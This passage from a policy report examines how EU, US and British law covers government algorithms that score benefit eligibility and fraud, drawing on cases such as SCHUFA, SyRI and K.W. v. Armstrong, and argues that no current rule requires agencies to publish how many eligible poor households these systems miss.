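A government can compare these designs only if it knows how many poor households its current system misses, and few agencies publish that figure. People in Europe and the United States have some legal rights when a computer helps decide their benefits, such as the right to an explanation or a hearing. These rights are most useful for challenging a refusal, so they do little for people who never applied. They also don't extend to most of the countries that use proxy means tests.

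### Benefit systems under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an introduction to the law, says it can be hard to tell whether a system has treated someone unfairly, for example when they apply for public benefits. The Act's list of high-risk uses therefore includes systems that help public authorities judge who is eligible for essential benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

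The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the high-risk category broadly, to include systems that only make recommendations, that rank applicants when money is short, or that affect how much a person receives. Fraud scores are also included, because a flag can delay or suspend a payment. Tax relief is outside the category, even if it gives the same families the same help. So are some systems that find people who may need support without judging whether they are eligible. An agency that looks for people missing out on benefits could therefore face fewer duties than one that looks for overpayments.

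A high-risk system must be accurate enough for its purpose. Its developer must use representative data, check for bias and make sure staff can override the results. The developer must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions, but can choose which measures to report. In the hypothetical district with 150 grants for 300 poor households, the developer could report 76% accuracy without mentioning that recall was 35%. The developer has to put the instructions in a public EU database, but outsiders will see only the measures it chose to report.

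Before a public body first uses such a system, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 27* reproduces this part of the Act, which requires the body to describe who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. The body sends the results to a national regulator. A careful assessment of a grant programme would mention poor households that the model is likely to miss, but the Act does not require an estimate of their number. National equality bodies can ask the regulator for documents, but these will show what share of poor households the model misses only if someone has calculated its recall.

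### Simple scores that may escape the Act

Developers can exempt a system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as translating an application. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to qualify a system. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted, and *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, says this will rule out many systems that assess eligibility for benefits. A proxy means test would almost certainly count as profiling, since the EU's definition includes using personal data to predict someone's economic situation.

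A more serious gap is that the Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude from this definition software that only follows rules written by people. If an EU country copied South Africa's bank check, which refuses anyone whose deposits exceed a fixed amount, the Act would not apply, however many eligible people it refused.

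The guidelines are less clear about regression, the method behind most proxy means tests. They exclude from the definition of an AI system those systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression", and they treat many years of use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, took the exclusion to apply to systems based on logistic regression. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, argues that it applies only to mathematical optimisation, so regression used for other purposes falls within the definition.

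ICCL's reading fits the rest of the guidelines better. The guidelines count learning from labelled data as an AI technique and give fraud detection as an example. A proxy means test learns its weights this way from surveyed consumption, and France's fraud score learns from audited files. But the guidelines aren't binding, and the question will remain open until the EU's Court of Justice rules on it.

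### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems. Its preamble, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated since publication, reports that these bodies had finished only one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026.

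Public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030, to bring systems already in use into compliance. If they significantly change a system's design after December 2027, they must comply from that date. CNAF, the French family benefits fund, began using its current fraud score in January 2026. Even if that score counts as an AI system, the main duties may not bind CNAF until 2030. The rule gives agencies a reason to put off redesigning old models, even though scores become less accurate as the models age.

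The amendment did not postpone the duty to list high-risk systems in the public database. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* notes that this duty formally applies from August 2026. The duty probably has little effect yet, because the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person harmed by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, it will probably have limited practical effect because data protection law already contains a similar right.

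### Data protection and the SCHUFA ruling

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, restricts decisions made entirely by computer that have legal or similarly serious effects. A benefit agency may still make such decisions if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. People can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid this rule by having an official sign off on whatever the score recommends. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, how it had calculated her score. It gave her only a general description and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to deal with someone. Otherwise,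 the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have had no duty to say.

The ruling should cover a grant programme that ranks households and accepts them in order until the money runs out. It is less clear whether the ruling covers a fraud score, because a flag leads to an investigation rather than directly to a refusal. The claimant's case gets stronger the more closely officials follow the score.

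In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled that handing over a complicated formula is not a sufficient explanation. The company has to explain in plain terms how it used the person's data, perhaps by saying how different data would have changed the result. Under such a rule, the widow in the earlier example could learn that drawing her water from a well would have lowered her predicted consumption from $54 to $34. This would tell her why she was refused, but it would not entitle her to a better prediction or to the grant.

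In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The new text would list when such decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

### The SyRI judgment in the Netherlands

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined work, tax, housing, debt and other such records from several public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Civil society groups and two individuals sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal.

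The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud, but objected that the state had not struck a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system worked. The law also did not require officials to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The court saw a risk of discrimination because the government had used the system only in neighbourhoods that it considered problem areas.

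The court did not ban fraud scores, and Rotterdam kept using its own model until 2021. The court also did not specify how accurate a lawful system would have to be. Its reasoning would be harder to apply to a grant programme that uses a short questionnaire, because the programme collects less information and the applicants supply it themselves.

### Federal guidance and due process in the United States

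In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. It defines an AI system as "high-impact" if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, and it lists decisions about access to federal benefits as an example. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, assessing their impact, monitoring them and offering people a way to appeal, though a senior official can waive these requirements. The memorandum replaced a 2024 version that also required agencies to check for unequal effects on different groups and to notify people harmed by a decision.

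The memorandum applies to federal agencies, which run some means-tested programmes themselves, such as Supplemental Security Income for poor people who are old or disabled. It does not apply to the states, which decide who gets Medicaid and food assistance.

The Constitution requires states to provide due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments. Courts have since applied due process to algorithms. Idaho used a formula to set care budgets for adults on Medicaid with developmental disabilities. When many budgets fell, recipients sued, and the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court held that the formula was too unreliable and that the state had not explained its decisions well enough for people to challenge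 them.

In Arkansas, disabled people sued after an algorithm cut their hours of home care. The lawsuits revealed that the software had mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy. State courts blocked the system, but their reason was that Arkansas had not given the public proper notice of the change. Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused thousands of unemployment claimants of fraud. In 2022, the state's highest court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of due process.

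In all three states, the people who sued were already receiving a benefit or had claimed one. The Supreme Court has never settled whether new applicants have the same constitutional protection as existing recipients. Someone who loses a care budget also knows what they lost, while a family that a model does not select may not know that they could have received a benefit.

### Equality duties and transparency records in Britain

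British public bodies must consider how their policies affect people with protected characteristics, such as age, disability, race and sex. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep its data confidential did not excuse the force. By that standard, the Department for Work and Pensions had a weak defence for scoring requests for benefit advances without testing for differences by race or sex.

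The equality duty requires an agency to consider equality, but not to achieve a particular result. It does not treat poverty as a protected characteristic, though Scotland and Wales have a separate duty on socio-economic disadvantage. A model that missed 40% of poor households in every protected group could therefore satisfy the equality duty. But if a cutoff puts one of these groups at a particular disadvantage, the agency may have to show that the cutoff is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

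Central government departments must also publish a record of each algorithm that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record describes what the tool does, what data it uses and what part officials play. Government policy has required this since 2024, but no Act of Parliament does. Departments can withhold information that might help fraudsters. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that no department had registered a tool since the requirement began, but some have now done so.

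Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes that law's limits on automated decisions but keeps people's right to challenge these decisions and ask for human review.

### Do any of these rules reveal exclusion?

The next table compares the rules on three duties that would make exclusion visible.

| Rule | Publish recall | Count people who never applied | Justify the cutoff |
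|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No | No |
| GDPR | No | No | Only explain its effect on the person |
| Human rights law, as in SyRI | No | No | Only if the intrusion on privacy is at issue |
| US federal memorandum | No | No | No |
| US due process | No | No | Only if the result is arbitrary |
| British equality law | No | No | Only if it disadvantages a protected group |
| British transparency records | No | No | No |

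An agency could still calculate recall as part of the tests that several of these rules require. But a test on past applications would leave out everyone who had not applied.

In the earlier example, the programme reached 395 of the 1,000 people in its target group. Of the 605 it did not reach, 100 had no record and 146 did not apply or could not be matched. These 246 people, about 41% of the 605, would usually have no decision to challenge. The model missed another 315, who could ask for an explanation if the agency told them about the decision. The last 44 were selected but not paid, and they would have the strongest claim.

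Governments sometimes publish better information for other reasons. The estimates of recall for Britain's Warm Home Discount, with and without its cutoff, come from an ordinary assessment of the policy's costs and benefits. Britain's welfare department estimates how many people are entitled to certain benefits but do not claim them. Ministries could publish both kinds of estimate for other programmes without waiting for the courts to decide whether a regression counts as AI.

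### What forced disclosure has achieved

Disclosure had the clearest effect in Idaho. Once the state had to hand over its formula, experts for the recipients found that the designers had discarded about two thirds of the historical records because of errors and gaps. The court could then rule on the formula itself. In the SyRI case, the government never disclosed the model, and that secrecy was one of the main reasons the government lost.

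Disclosure has led to less change where no court was ready to act on it. Kenya's health authority was still using its questionnaire to set premiums six months after journalists published their reconstruction of its model. Britain's welfare department released a fairness analysis with the names of the affected groups blacked out, and kept the model. CNAF published the code of its fraud score while a case against it was before the courts. Critics could then argue about the actual variables, but CNAF continued to use the score.

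These are a few well-known cases, so they don't show how often disclosure works, but they do suggest that the type of information disclosed matters. A formula lets outsiders see which traits raise or lower a score, but they need data on real households to find out how many poor people the formula misses. The Kenyan journalists could estimate exclusion errors only because they also obtained the survey.

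### The arguments for secrecy

Agencies that keep a score's workings secret most often argue that people would cheat if they knew them. The Dutch government said this about SyRI, and Sweden's Social Insurance Agency gave a similar reason for withholding details of its model. The risk is real where applicants supply the answers themselves, as the widow did when asked about her tap.

Disclosure is less likely to encourage cheating when it covers facts that applicants cannot change or hide. Britain published every combination of building type, age and size that qualified for the Warm Home Discount, and applicants can't change the age of their homes. And secrecy doesn't always prevent cheating. Jordan's National Aid Fund kept its weights secret, but some villagers guessed that owning a car counted against them and registered their cars in other people's names. An agency might reasonably withhold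 the weights on answers it can't verify, but that would not justify withholding recall, because knowing that a programme misses 40% of poor households doesn't help applicants manipulate their answers.

Security and privacy are good reasons not to release household records, even without names, because a combination of traits can identify a family. They are weaker reasons to withhold totals if the groups are large enough. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming trade secrets can show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A government can also avoid such disputes by requiring disclosure in its contract with the supplier.

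The best objection to publishing recall is the cost of measuring it. A consumption survey in Kyrgyzstan costs $49 per household, so interviewing 2,000 households would cost about $98,000. If 600 of them were poor and the programme reached 60% of those, the recall estimate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more if the interviews were clustered in a few places. The survey would be too expensive for a very small programme, but it would cost far less than the $31 million needed to revisit every household in a typical national registry. If the agency sampled the whole population instead of only its applicants, the survey would also count poor households that never applied.
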